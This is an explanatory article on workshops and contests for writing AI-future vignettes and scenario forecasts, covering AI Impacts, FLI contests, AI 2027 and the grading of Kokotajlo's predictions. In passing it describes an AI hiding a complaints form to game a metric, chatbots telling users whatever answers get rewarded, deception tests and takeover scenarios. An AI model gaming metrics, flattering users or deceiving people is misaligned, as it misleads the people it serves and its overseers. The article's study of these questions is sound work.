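# Workshops and contests for writing stories about the future of AI

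## What AI future vignettes are and why people write them in groups

An AI future vignette is a short, concrete story about how artificial intelligence might develop and affect society. An essay can warn in general terms that AI may concentrate power, but a vignette has to specify the dates, companies, officials and order of events. Since 2021, several research groups and foundations have brought people together to write these stories, either in workshops where they spend a day or two criticising each other's drafts or in contests for prize money.

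AI Impacts and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are the two most important organisations in this history. AI Impacts (2021) is a small think tank that describes its work as "answering decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence". In June 2021, it announced a vignettes workshop with the line "Write down how AI will go down!" FLI is a non-profit that, according to its page for the *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. In 2022, it ran the best-known contest.

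### Possible, desirable, likely

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes vignettes as "concrete plausible future histories of AI development and its social impacts". The writer claims only that things could go this way. Vignettes are still useful because many views about AI are abstract enough to hide gaps in the reasoning. Someone who believes that AI could wipe out humanity, or that a certain safety plan would prevent it, should be able to tell a story in which that happens and no step seems implausible to an informed reader. If nobody can, that counts somewhat against the view, though the writers may just have lacked imagination.

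A worldbuild is a contest entry that describes one imagined future world through a timeline, stories, answers to set questions and a piece of art, video or music. Its author claims the world is desirable. When the Future of Life Institute launched its 2022 contest, it told entrants that worldbuilding "is not prediction" and that their worlds had to be plausible and aspirational but did not have to be probable.

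A scenario forecast is a detailed future history that its writer presents as a best guess at what will happen. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025 (Wikiwand, *AI Futures Project*). Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the journalist Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying "to actually just predict what's going to happen" (jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*).

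In one invented example, the American government takes over a private AI laboratory in 2031, puts an official in charge and sends soldiers to guard the data centre.

If a vignette includes a government takeover of an AI laboratory, its writer has to explain which law the president used and why the engineers stayed when they could have found other work the same afternoon. A vignette that explains these things well succeeds even if its writer thinks a takeover has only a one in twenty chance of happening. A critic's comment might also lead a writer to add a takeover. In *Vignettes workshop*, the call for the AI Impacts workshop, Kokotajlo (2021) gave an example of the comments he wanted participants to make: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" A writer whose story had the government doing nothing while a laboratory built a world-changing machine would have to respond, and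 could do so by including a takeover.

Someone writing a worldbuild that includes the takeover works backwards from a good 2045, so she has to explain how the takeover turned out well, or at least did no lasting damage. Perhaps the laboratory became a public utility, and one of her short stories follows a nurse who uses its diagnostic service without wondering who owns it. She cannot use a takeover that ends in permanent military rule, even though it may be just as plausible. FLI's own model world of 2019 includes a milder version of the event, in which the US government contracts with Google in 2037 to form a national strategic AI centre, without seizing anything.

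A forecaster writes the events she thinks most likely. If she gives the takeover a 30 per cent chance and thinks a big defence contract more likely, she writes the contract, even if it is duller to read. Her story as a whole can still be unlikely. If it has ten steps, each 80 per cent probable once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Kokotajlo concedes this and calls the probability of "literally this scenario" extremely small. He claims instead that the story will broadly resemble what happens, which is harder to score than a prediction of a dated event.

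People who teach foresight draw a similar line. Slides from bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, separate "explorative" scenarios (what could happen?) from "normative" ones (where do we want to go?), and set both apart from forecasting. In practice, writers often cross these lines. Kokotajlo, who admits his memory of the AI Impacts workshop is "pretty rusty", recalls that participants read the same instructions differently. He and some others wrote dated timelines, while many wrote fiction about a character's day. He wrote his draft in a couple of hours, then spent about two months of half-time work expanding it into *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario forecast that he published as a blog post. The draft's history shows that a text can change form once its author endorses it as a prediction.

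### AGI, ASI, alignment and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as humans at every cognitive task, but organisers vary in how strictly they define it. *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019), written for a Future of Life Institute summit, used the term for systems that learn and reason flexibly across many domains, "though at varying levels of capability", and that could stand in for people in a range of jobs. The template for a 2024 forecasting workshop, *[Your name]'s AGI scenario*, suggested a much stricter definition, under which AGI is as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, while faster and cheaper than human labour. A system that translates well but is a poor lawyer might meet the 2019 definition. It would not meet the 2024 one, which requires a system skilled enough to replace the best researchers in the laboratory that built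 it.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The 2024 template gauges "far" by the gap between the best humans and the median professional, so ASI would exceed the best humans by that same gap.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. It fails if, for example, a company tells a system to reduce customer complaints and the system hides the complaints form, which lowers the number of complaints without fixing the problems behind them. With a weak system, someone notices and puts the form back. Many of the stories are about systems that are too capable, or too well placed, for anyone to catch and correct the failure.

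Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers call it fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes years. A commenter under FLI's 2022 launch post defined it more exactly, using economic growth. In a slow takeoff, the economy goes through a full eight-year doubling before its first two-year doubling. Those doublings correspond to growth of about 9 and 41 per cent a year. By that measure, the world FLI imagined in 2019, with growth of around 10 per cent a year and perhaps 20 per cent in the early 2040s, is on the slow side.

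These definitions partly determine the plot. With the loose meaning of AGI and a slow takeoff, the government in the takeover story can hold hearings for three years and then act. With the strict meaning and a fast takeoff, it may have a few weeks, and officials may not learn that the system exists until it is too late to act.

### Why write in company

A single person can write these stories, and some of the best-known examples started that way. One reason to write them in groups is that a lone author has blind spots, since they control every character and never meet resistance. In January 2019, participants in an FLI strategy workshop played out "Probable, Possible, Surprising Futures" of AI. *Strategy Workshop Summary* (Cussins, 2019) reports that, among other frustrations, players felt short of tools "even if they held a position of seemingly great power", and that poor coordination,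 even within one group, made decisive action harder. A lone author could easily have let the powerful character act without these obstacles.

Groups also come up with ideas that nobody had planned to write about. While drafting *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors periodically played war games, in which people act as governments and companies. In one game, the players had their very capable AI systems design a lie detector that worked. Leaders could then test each other's officials for treaty violations, which made a treaty possible. The president could also test his own staff for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team "just weren't thinking about" this before.

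A workshop can also give people a set time and place to write a scenario they have long meant to write. Lifland, who helped run one such workshop, thought this was its main value, and called it "a forcing function" in his write-up, *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*. Participants generally rated the writing above the discussion, so discussion may matter less than organisers expect, at least where participants already know the subject well.

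### The 2019 summit

FLI had tried having a group imagine the future together two years before the AI Impacts workshop. From 28 to 31 March 2019 it held the Augmented Intelligence Summit at a retreat campus in Scotts Valley, California, to test whether a mixed group could produce a "collective, concrete, realistic vision of a positive AI future". The organisers gave participants a single future, Earth 2045, instead of asking each to bring their own, and described its assumptions as "not predictions, nor necessarily goals".

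In Earth 2045, AGI exists, but people have managed it carefully. Three human-controlled systems of AI services, one each in the American, European and Chinese spheres, keep the peace under verifiable agreements and prevent anyone from building a rival. Under a "Windfall Clause", AI companies give away part of their profits above a very high level, and a trust distributes the money to everyone on Earth. By 2044 the trust handles a fifth of global GDP. Automation has still caused "massive social issues", and the Western blocs regard China as a full surveillance state. The timeline left several years blank for participants to fill.

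*AIS Program* (Gronlund, 2019) sets out how workshop participants were to imagine a future world, Earth 2045, together. On the first evening, groups of five to seven invent a character and imagine a day in that person's life. The next morning, about fifteen groups each take one system, such as education or democratic processes, and work out what it would have to look like and how the world got there. A joint session then merges the results into a single timeline. Red teams attack the imagined world and blue teams defend it. On the third day, participants play people in that world pursuing their own goals.

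The 2022 contest reused much of the summit's format, including the year 2045, the three powers in balance, the timeline and the day in the life. The main change was that each team built its own world within a short list of fixed facts, so the organisers could compare many futures, whereas the summit had produced one. FLI also said in 2022 that several of its policy initiatives had begun at the summit, which helps explain why it wanted more of them.

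### How organisers shape the stories

The prompt is everything the organisers tell writers to produce, including any fixed assumptions and set questions. The Future of Life Institute has used opposite prompts in two contests. Entrants in 2022 had to accept that the world of 2045 "is not dystopian". Entrants to *Superintelligence Imagined*, its 2024 contest for creative work in any medium, had to address the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Because each prompt called for a particular outlook, readers can't tell from the entries whether the people who wrote them were optimists.

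Critique starts with an existing draft. At AI Impacts, writers revise in response to comments on realism until the comments die down. More than 100 people commented on a late draft of *AI 2027*. Critique can remove mistakes, but it also pulls a story towards what its critics find believable. A constitutional lawyer and a machine-learning engineer would ask for changes to different paragraphs of the takeover story.

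The vignettes that reach readers have been selected, so they may not represent what all the writers believed. Sometimes judges choose. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* drew 144 teams and 352 people from 44 countries, and judges picked 20 worldbuilds as finalists. In other cases, writers decide whether to share their work. At Lifland's workshop, 23 people filled in the feedback form, and six agreed to share their scenarios. AI Impacts describes its online collection as a subset of the vignettes from its project "or similar".

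The stories depend on who takes part as well as on the prompt, and the two effects are easy to confuse. If most of the stories from a workshop feature a government takeover, the prompt may have encouraged it, or many participants may have spent the past year reading about the subject. One way to find out is to give the same prompt to a different group. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, argue that the central storytellers about AI (big technology companies, popular media and science fiction authors) "represent particular demographics and motivations", and that many other storytellers are missing.

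The events here widened that circle somewhat, but still drew on established institutions and communities. The 2019 summit cost $495 to attend, and its speakers came from places such as MIT, Berkeley and Princeton. AI Impacts did not require literary skill or realistic views, and people could come just to criticise, but the workshop met in an online space belonging to LessWrong, a forum whose readers already worried about AI. Some participants and organisers of Lifland's workshop worked in the industry. FLI wanted its 2022 contest to reach beyond "the EA and extreme risk communities" (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), and it admitted that creative people were under-represented in its network. It made that appeal on the movement's own forum, where one commenter on the launch post later became a finalist. The count of 44 countries suggests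 that the contest reached much further than the workshops.

### The events, 2019 to 2026

- March 2019: FLI holds the Augmented Intelligence Summit.
- June 2021: AI Impacts runs its online vignettes workshop on the 25th and 26th, after a smaller trial day some months before. In October it publishes its description of the AI Vignettes Project.
- January to June 2022: FLI runs its worldbuilding contest, with a prize purse of up to $100,000.
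- May to August 2024: FLI takes entries for Superintelligence Imagined. The institute's results page for the contest reports more than 180 submissions and $70,000 in prizes.
- Late 2024: the organisers of Lifland's workshop run a simplified version at The Curve, a conference on AI.
- April 2025: the AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027*. A contest for rival scenarios follows and draws about 15 entries, most of them, in Kokotajlo's opinion, of very low quality.
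- November 2025: entries close for FLI's Keep the Future Human contest. The Future of Life Institute required them to engage with an essay by Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, who judged them with colleagues. More than 300 arrived, and the winners shared over $100,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025).
- June 2026: entries close for the $10,000 AI Futures Challenge. In Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, the organisers, a programme of the non-profit Foresight Institute, invite people to "imagine a future where AI has gone right" and list hopefulness among the judging criteria.
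- July 2026: entries close for the first Protopian Prize, which offers $5,000 in each of two categories of short fiction, as Schroeder, in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, announced; he is one of the judges. In the Protopian Prize's *Seminar* notice, "protopian" means a future that gets better by steady increments and never becomes perfect.

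## Revising a story until critics find it realistic

AI Impacts has a four-step "current intended method" for writing its vignettes. Someone drafts a story about the future of AI, asks other people to comment on its realism, revises it in response, and keeps asking and revising "until realism critiques subside". AI Impacts does not set a number of rounds or critics.

A realism critique points out an implausible step in a story so that the writer can change it. In the call for the June 2021 workshop, Kokotajlo followed the sample comment about the US government with another, for a story in which twenty nations promise each other not to build "agent AI", meaning AI that pursues goals on its own. The critic asks the writer to say more about why and how. The writer might then add a disaster that frightened all twenty governments and a system of inspections, or might find that no explanation works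 and cut the treaty.

AI Impacts gives five purposes for the project: to check whether abstract views have plausible concrete versions, to improve people's intuitions by working through concrete cases, to find subjects worth wider thought from themes that recur across the stories, to make thinking about the future less biased by providing a fuller set of examples, and to keep a collection that other people can use. Critique helps most with the first. It does little to reduce bias, because it improves whichever stories people happen to bring, and the project has no systematic way of choosing them.

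### Two days in June 2021

Kokotajlo ran the workshop with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, based on an idea from John Salvatier. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where Kokotajlo then worked, supported it, according to the version of the call that AI Impacts (2021) posted on LessWrong. The organisers suggested that people come on the Friday if the event counted as work for them, on the Saturday if it counted as play, and on both days if they were keen. They planned to start at 10 a.m. California time and finish at about 4 p.m. Participants would discuss the project, then write or criticise in stretches, with conversation in between.

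Someone who came on both days had about twelve hours, including the talk. That is enough time to draft a short story and answer a few readers, but not to write a long future history. Someone who knew a lot about export law, for example, could come only as a critic and spend the day on other people's drafts. Writers could start from unrealistic views, because "the idea is to get down what you have and improve it". The organisers wanted participants to understand their own views better, and let them decide whether to publish anything.

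AI Impacts had tested the format some months earlier at a "Vignettes Day", which it called "fun and interesting". Its project description, updated in August 2022, still listed two small workshops, presumably the trial day and the June event.

### The public collection

AI Impacts keeps the project's stories in a wider catalogue, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), which it first published two months before the June workshop. The catalogue lists drafts from the project alongside mainstream entertainment and stories that other people wrote to understand the future of AI. Readers can filter the list by theme, such as "failure modes" or "largeness of mindspace" (the idea that possible minds could differ enormously from human ones), and by type of scenario, such as "fast takeoff", "government project" or "brain emulations" (software copies of human brains).

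Each story can also have a rating for how strongly AI Impacts recommends it to people thinking about the future of AI. The rating combines realism, ease of reading and how well the story evokes a particular useful intuition. AI Impacts calls it "very rough and probably not consistent". The rating also doesn't show whether a story survived criticism, because a gripping story with a serious gap in its logic could score as well as a sound but dull one. Many entries have gaps, which AI Impacts marks as "unfinished". The project's own drafts usually stay open for comments, so critics can still object years after the workshop.

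Two LessWrong posts link back to the workshop's call. "The Language of Bird" is from 27 June 2021, the day after the workshop ended, and "Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over The World" is from 6 July. The writers may have drafted them at the workshop, as the dates fit, but the links don't prove it.

One commenter posted a vignette under the call. In it, AI makes it easy to generate persuasive ideologies, and most people fall for them. Ideologues crowd out researchers, neighbours fight small civil wars, and society struggles to make chips as good as the old ones. The technology for generating ideologies is then lost because its inventors had not shared it widely, and many years of stagnation follow. Nobody in the thread asked how a technology that had persuaded most people could vanish, or why no government stepped in, so under a literal reading of the stopping rule, the vignette was finished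 when it was posted.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The best-documented vignette from the workshop is Kokotajlo's own, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote the first half there and the second, harder half afterwards. He explains that he first wrote a history of 2022, then treated it as if it had happened and wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He argues that most authors start with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events unfold forwards and aren't arranged to make a point.

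In his version of 2022, large companies have models that handle images as well as text, and chatbots are fun but shallow. Programmers start to build what he calls bureaucracies, programs that call a language model several times and combine the results, much as an office divides a job among clerks. In 2023, training costs hundreds of millions of dollars and "the hype is insane". In 2024, the companies stop building much bigger models, the hype fades, and the United States and China fight over chips. Political campaigns and governments use AI to make propaganda.

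In 2025, an AI system matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Developers now care less about making models bigger than about letting them run for longer before they answer. Safety researchers set traps to see whether AI systems will deceive people, and get results so mixed that anyone can cite them for any conclusion. In 2026, developers use the techniques from Diplomacy to build AI assistants that work. By then, the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Users keep asking chatbots about the chatbots' own feelings, and the chatbots learn to give whatever answers people reward.

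Kokotajlo meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, and published the earlier years first.

The comments after publication changed the text very little. Kokotajlo had written that most of America gets its news from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites. Grace objected that many Americans over 40 rely on television, radio and print, and that many people who read news online go straight to news sites. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably exaggerated and added her objection in brackets, but he didn't change the sentence or the propaganda plot that depended on it. After learning that people in China already spent $420 million a year on chatbots, he also added a forecast that the world market would grow by more than 30 per cent a year.

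Another reader doubted that the internet could split into separate territories so quickly. Kokotajlo conceded that a complete set of right-wing internet services by about 2024 was probably too bold and said he should think more about it. But he never rewrote that part, and the finished story still has a "Christian Coalition" with its own email client, social network and payment processor in 2026.

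Critics may have prompted more changes before publication. Kokotajlo thanked everyone at the workshop, staff at AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and people who had read his drafts, but he did not list what each of them had changed.

### Grading the predictions

The most systematic grading came in February 2025, when *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (Spicer, 2025) marked 35 predictions from the story's sections for 2022 to 2024 as right, partly right or wrong.

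| Mark | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions marked | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 50 per cent for 2023 and 44 per cent for 2024. The totals shown here for partly right and wrong predictions are the sums of Spicer's yearly figures, and differ slightly from the totals he printed. He thought Kokotajlo had done better on technical claims than on the effects on society, and had underestimated what AI systems would be able to do.

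Spicer also scored how hard each prediction had been to make, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The research firm Arb had graded the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's predictions on the same scale. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 out of 2 for correctness, against Asimov's 0.82. When Spicer multiplied correctness by difficulty, Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Asimov 2.50. Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since Asimov was looking an average of 36 years ahead.

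These marks are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, mostly went by intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. One of the predictions that impressed him most was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. He first cited as evidence a model whose training had used less than a tenth of that. A commenter suggested a better match, Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, and Spicer swapped it in. He had marked the prediction before he had good evidence for it, though it may well deserve the mark.

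Other graders had closer ties to the author. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, declared that Kokotajlo "got it all right". Alexander (2025) then qualified this in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that an AI system would beat people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted had not come.

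In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* went through the story with Kokotajlo and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". She credited him with expecting revenue to cover training costs in 2023, and with foreseeing the shift towards longer-running systems and the year of the AI assistant. They agreed that he had been wrong to expect new chip factories to ease the shortage in 2024, since most were late and the shortage got worse. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he later allowed that nobody outside the platforms and bot farms has good data. He had also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but thought he should have worked out the cost, because a model has to process a lot of visual data to follow a game and companies would earn little from it.

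He has changed his mind more than once about chatbots that talk about their feelings. In October 2023 he expected the few companies with the best models to resist public demand and keep their chatbots bland. By 2026 he thought his original forecast was partly right, because chatbots' stock denials of having feelings had not lasted.

None of these graders compared the story with a rival one from the same year. In 2021, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later held its errors against him to produce an equally detailed story that they had written at the time. One reader replied with a list of dated milestones that took half an hour to write, such as a model accurate enough to pass the multistate bar exam in 2023. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the score reflects unusual foresight rather than trends that any close observer could have extended.

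The workshop method is even harder to credit for the story's accuracy. Graders picked Kokotajlo's story after events had made it look good, and a fair test would grade every vignette from June 2021. Kokotajlo attributed his accuracy to years of following the field, and told jasmi.news that dozens of people could probably have written something as accurate. The revisions on public record are small, and he didn't make the one that would have helped most.

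### Why criticism stops

When critics stop objecting to a story, the writer can't tell from their silence whether the story is sound, the critics are tired, or they share the writer's assumptions.

While working on the story, Kokotajlo often reached a step that seemed implausible, concluded "I can't think of anything more plausible at the moment," and moved on. He published when he knew of no equally detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible to him. This standard is easier to meet than revising until critics have no objections. It is also more honest for a long story, since a critic can nearly always find something to object to.

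Even a busy comment thread can leave a draft untested if critics argue about things outside the story. In a later note under *What 2026 looks like*, written after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo mentioned that he had expected the story to continue to a singularity and perhaps "dysonswarms", vast arrays of solar collectors around the sun, by about 2028 or 2029. A reader disagreed, and Kokotajlo asked whether the reader had other disagreements, "ideally about what'll happen by 2026". The exchange instead continued for dozens of comments about whether sunlight could melt the machinery on Mercury, and someone who had co-written a paper on the subject joined in. The argument was detailed but had no bearing on any sentence in the story.

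The same note describes agreement that worried him more. Readers who expected advanced AI to take 20 years or more had told him that the story seemed about right, though his own median estimate had been about 2029. He thought they had accepted each year of the story without seeing what the years together implied, because AI systems with the abilities in his 2026 would already be close to speeding up AI research and to being able to take over. If he was right, critics who find every step of a story realistic may still reject its conclusion.

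Shared assumptions are easiest to see in what the group got wrong. In both Kokotajlo's story and the vignette in the comment thread, written the same summer, AI-generated persuasion wrecks public reasoning. AI Impacts hoped that recurring themes would show what deserved more thought, but a theme can recur because the participants were all already worried about it. Including a wider range of people might not have helped in this case, since Collier points out that in 2021 even people who were relatively sceptical about AI worried about misinformation.

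Organisers could adapt ecologists' method for counting fish to estimate how many faults their critics have missed. Suppose that two critics read the same draft separately. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second critic caught half of the first one's faults, so it is reasonable to guess that she caught half of all the faults, which would make the total 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The estimate is only reliable if the critics are independent. If they read the same forum and worry about the same things, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With ten faults in common, the same calculation gives a total of 12, all of which the critics have already found.

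### Ten steps

A story that has passed every test of this kind can still be very unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. If critics find the weak points and the writer revises every step until it is 90 per cent likely, the chance more than triples to about 35 per cent. The story will still probably go wrong somewhere. For an even chance, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely.

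Critics also ask for more detail, and each added detail can turn out to be wrong. The writer with the treaty between twenty nations has to add the disaster, the inspections and perhaps the name of the inspectorate. If the revisions raise the probability of each step to 90 per cent but turn ten steps into twenty, the chance that the whole story comes true is about 12 per cent, close to where it started. Readers may not notice, because people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though adding detail can never make a story more probable. Kokotajlo's section on 2024 mentions "Harris' election" in passing. Nothing else in the story depends on who won, but that detail alone made the complete history false.

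When AI Impacts asks critics whether a vignette is plausible, they can most usefully judge whether each step could follow from the last. This is different from estimating how likely the whole story is, or how likely its ending is, since other events may lead to the same ending. In Kokotajlo's vignette, developers train language models on Diplomacy and other games, then use what they learned to build assistants. He told Collier that developers actually trained the models on maths, coding and web research problems. The assistants still arrived at about the time he expected. A critic who talked him out of the Diplomacy step would have made the story more accurate without changing its ending.

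## Asking each writer for a best guess

Lifland and his co-organisers made every participant commit to a forecast, whereas a critic at an AI Impacts workshop could call a step implausible without saying what would happen instead. At the event he describes in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, each participant first wrote a story in five stages from the present to ASI. In the second session, groups of three read, discussed and revised one another's stories. The groups could keep talking and rewriting as they liked in a third session, and the event closed with a short round of feedback.

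Asking for a best guess changes how a writer revises. If a reader doubts that a laboratory could keep its best system secret for a year, the writer has to decide whether she still expects that, rather than just add a reason for the secrecy. She may have to cut the year to a month.

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, but these replies measure satisfaction. Nobody can tell at the end of a workshop whether their forecast about superintelligence has improved, and the organisers had no comparison group that spent the same hours reading or arguing without writing. Respondents preferred writing to discussion, but this is also hard to interpret, because a participant whose readers found a hole in her story may have enjoyed the discussion least but learned the most from it.

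The six scenarios that participants shared, three of them anonymously, gave outsiders something to check. The rough notes for one, by a participant named Ajeya, included specific figures for computing power, which let a reader compare them with his own calculation. He found that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do about 6.5 × 10²⁵ calculations in a month, near the 9 × 10²⁵ that the notes gave for Google's Gemini Ultra, a figure from the research group Epoch. Lifland replied that Epoch had since changed its figure, to 7.7 × 10²⁵ in one place and 5 × 10²⁵ in another.

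### If the story came true this far

To guide the discussion, the organisers asked reviewers to imagine that a colleague's story had come true up to a certain stage. Each reviewer then gave a new median for ASI, the date they thought it equally likely to arrive before or after. They also gave new probabilities for a good future and for disempowerment, in which humanity loses control over what happens to it.

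An invented example shows why this is useful. Ines has written a story in which ASI arrives in 2033. Her reviewers, Tom and Joan, both start with a median estimate of 2050.

| How much of Ines's story has come true | Tom's median | Joan's median |
|---|---|---|
| None of it | 2050 | 2050 |
| Stage 1 (2028): AI agents finish month-long programming jobs alone | 2048 | 2049 |
| Stage 2 (2029): a company lets agents choose its experiments | 2046 | 2048 |
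| Stage 3 (2030): agents do all of the company's research | 2035 | 2046 |
| Stage 4 (2032): agents design and run new chip factories | 2034 | 2036 |

If the three had compared only their dates, Tom and Joan would have seemed to agree. But Tom's median falls by 11 years at stage 3. He accepts that automated research would lead to ASI quickly, but doubts that companies will automate it by 2030. Joan's median barely changes at stage 3, because she thinks even brilliant researchers would have to wait for chips. Ines should ask Tom what human researchers do that agents can't, and ask Joan how much progress depends on hardware.

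Some of the movement has less interesting causes. By stage 4 it is 2032 and ASI hasn't arrived, so nobody can still give a date of 2031. A reviewer who has just imagined Ines being right three times in a row may also start to trust her about everything else.

The answers are also easy to misremember. Tom might put the chance of disempowerment at 40 per cent if the story comes true through stage 3, but give the story only a 5 per cent chance of getting that far. This path then adds two percentage points to his overall estimate. If he remembers only the 40 per cent, the exercise will have made him more worried than his own beliefs justify.

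Romeo Dean, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and a colleague ran a version of the workshop for AISST, a student AI safety group at Harvard. They removed the part where participants estimated the chances of ASI and doom by the end of each other's scenarios, and thought this improved the workshop. Participants read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours switching between silent writing and talking in small groups.

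The organisers also asked for forecasts on seven benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. Participants predicted the results as of 31 January 2025 through private questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The benchmarks included GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (fixing real software bugs) and a chatbot's rating in a public arena where users vote for the better of two answers. In hindsight, the organisers would have kept about three benchmarks or allowed much more time.

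A writer can learn from her benchmark forecasts within months, while the end of her scenario may take decades to check. But the forecasts test a narrower skill. Someone could predict all seven results correctly and still be wrong about whether a company can automate its research, or about how a government would respond if the company did.

### Fourteen questions in 75 minutes

For The Curve in late 2024, the organisers cut the five stages to two. The participants' form, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, gives writers 35 minutes for the run-up to the first AGI and 40 minutes for what comes after, and advises organisers to allow longer if they can. It asks writers for a "genuine best guess" and tells them to err on the side of being specific, while acknowledging that any forecast this specific will be inaccurate.

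Each stage comes with seven suggested questions. For the run-up, writers consider when someone will create AGI, who will do it first and how far behind the others will be. They also consider what training method and safety techniques the developer will use, who will find out and how they will react, whether anyone will steal the system or its secrets, and what goals the system will have.

For the second stage, writers consider whether AGI automates AI research and how much it speeds that research up, whether it leads to ASI, how its owners use it, and when the public gets access. The remaining questions cover geopolitics, international coordination, the goals of later systems, and the ending, including who gets the resources of space. A writer who answered all fourteen questions would have a little over five minutes for each.

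The form's biggest assumption is in its main instruction, to depict "how AGI is eventually created in year X". Someone who expects no AGI this century cannot express that view on it. The original workshop made a stronger assumption, since its stories ran to ASI, whereas writers at The Curve could have AGI stall and explain why.

The questions also treat the first AGI as a single event, with an identifiable creator and rivals close behind. Suppose a writer expects AI to get better at one job after another, affecting translators in one year and accountants five years later, with no day on which anyone could announce AGI. Because the form's definition of AGI covers every cognitive task, she has to date its arrival by the last task AI learns to do. Most of what interests her then happens in the first 35 minutes, where nearly all the questions are about the laboratory.

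The fourteen questions hardly cover ordinary people. None mentions wages, schools or elections, though the last one covers what happens to humanity on Earth. The questions are optional, but under time pressure most people will probably answer them. To measure how much the list shapes the scenarios, organisers could ask half the participants only to "describe the world in 2040" and count how often races and stolen systems still appear.

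The journalist Jasmine Sun planned a workshop with looser rules. On jasmi.news, she proposed a half-day in San Francisco for people without special expertise. Participants would write for a couple of hours and compare predictions for a couple more. They could forecast only the effects on jobs, for example, or only relations between the United States and China. She saw the value of dates but didn't think a story strictly needed them.

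Dates make the stories much easier to compare. Kokotajlo told her about a similar exercise in which people had three hours to write. The organisers printed the scenarios and taped them along a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest, and people walked along it as if in a gallery. Two writers could find the year in which their stories diverged and start their discussion there.

### What imagining a future does to belief

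Lifland argues that writing a scenario can clarify a person's views, for instance by revealing that two of them conflict. Psychologists have found that imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, even when the person has learned nothing new about it.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance of victory than those who imagined Ford winning. The experimenter chose which winner each student imagined, so the difference could not reflect better evidence about Carter.

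In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, though their predictions of the season's record did not differ. Carroll also had some students explain the imagined event. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only pictured it, although organisers of scenario workshops prize such explanations.

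Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding to personal events in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime then thought it more likely to happen to them. In another experiment, the researchers told some people about the benefits of cable television and had others imagine enjoying them. The two groups gave similar answers about whether cable would become popular. Imagining something may therefore change what people expect for themselves without changing what they expect for the country, so the effect may be less of a concern for people who write about the whole world.

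Someone who revises a story imagines the same events repeatedly. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, tested the effect of such repetition on 30 students. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects, and the researchers combined these at random into cues for imagining positive, negative and neutral events in the next five years. On the day of the test, the students imagined half the events once and half four times, then rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5.

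| Type of event | Plausibility after imagining once | Plausibility after imagining four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increases in plausibility were statistically significant for positive and negative events but not for neutral ones. Before repetition, students rated emotional events as less plausible than neutral ones, and afterward the gap was gone. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in ease, detail and emotional arousal, though Szpunar and Schacter caution that these are correlations. The study also differs from story writing, since the students pictured encounters with people they knew, for a few seconds at a time. Still, a story that ends in extinction or utopia is highly emotional, and its writer may return to it for months.

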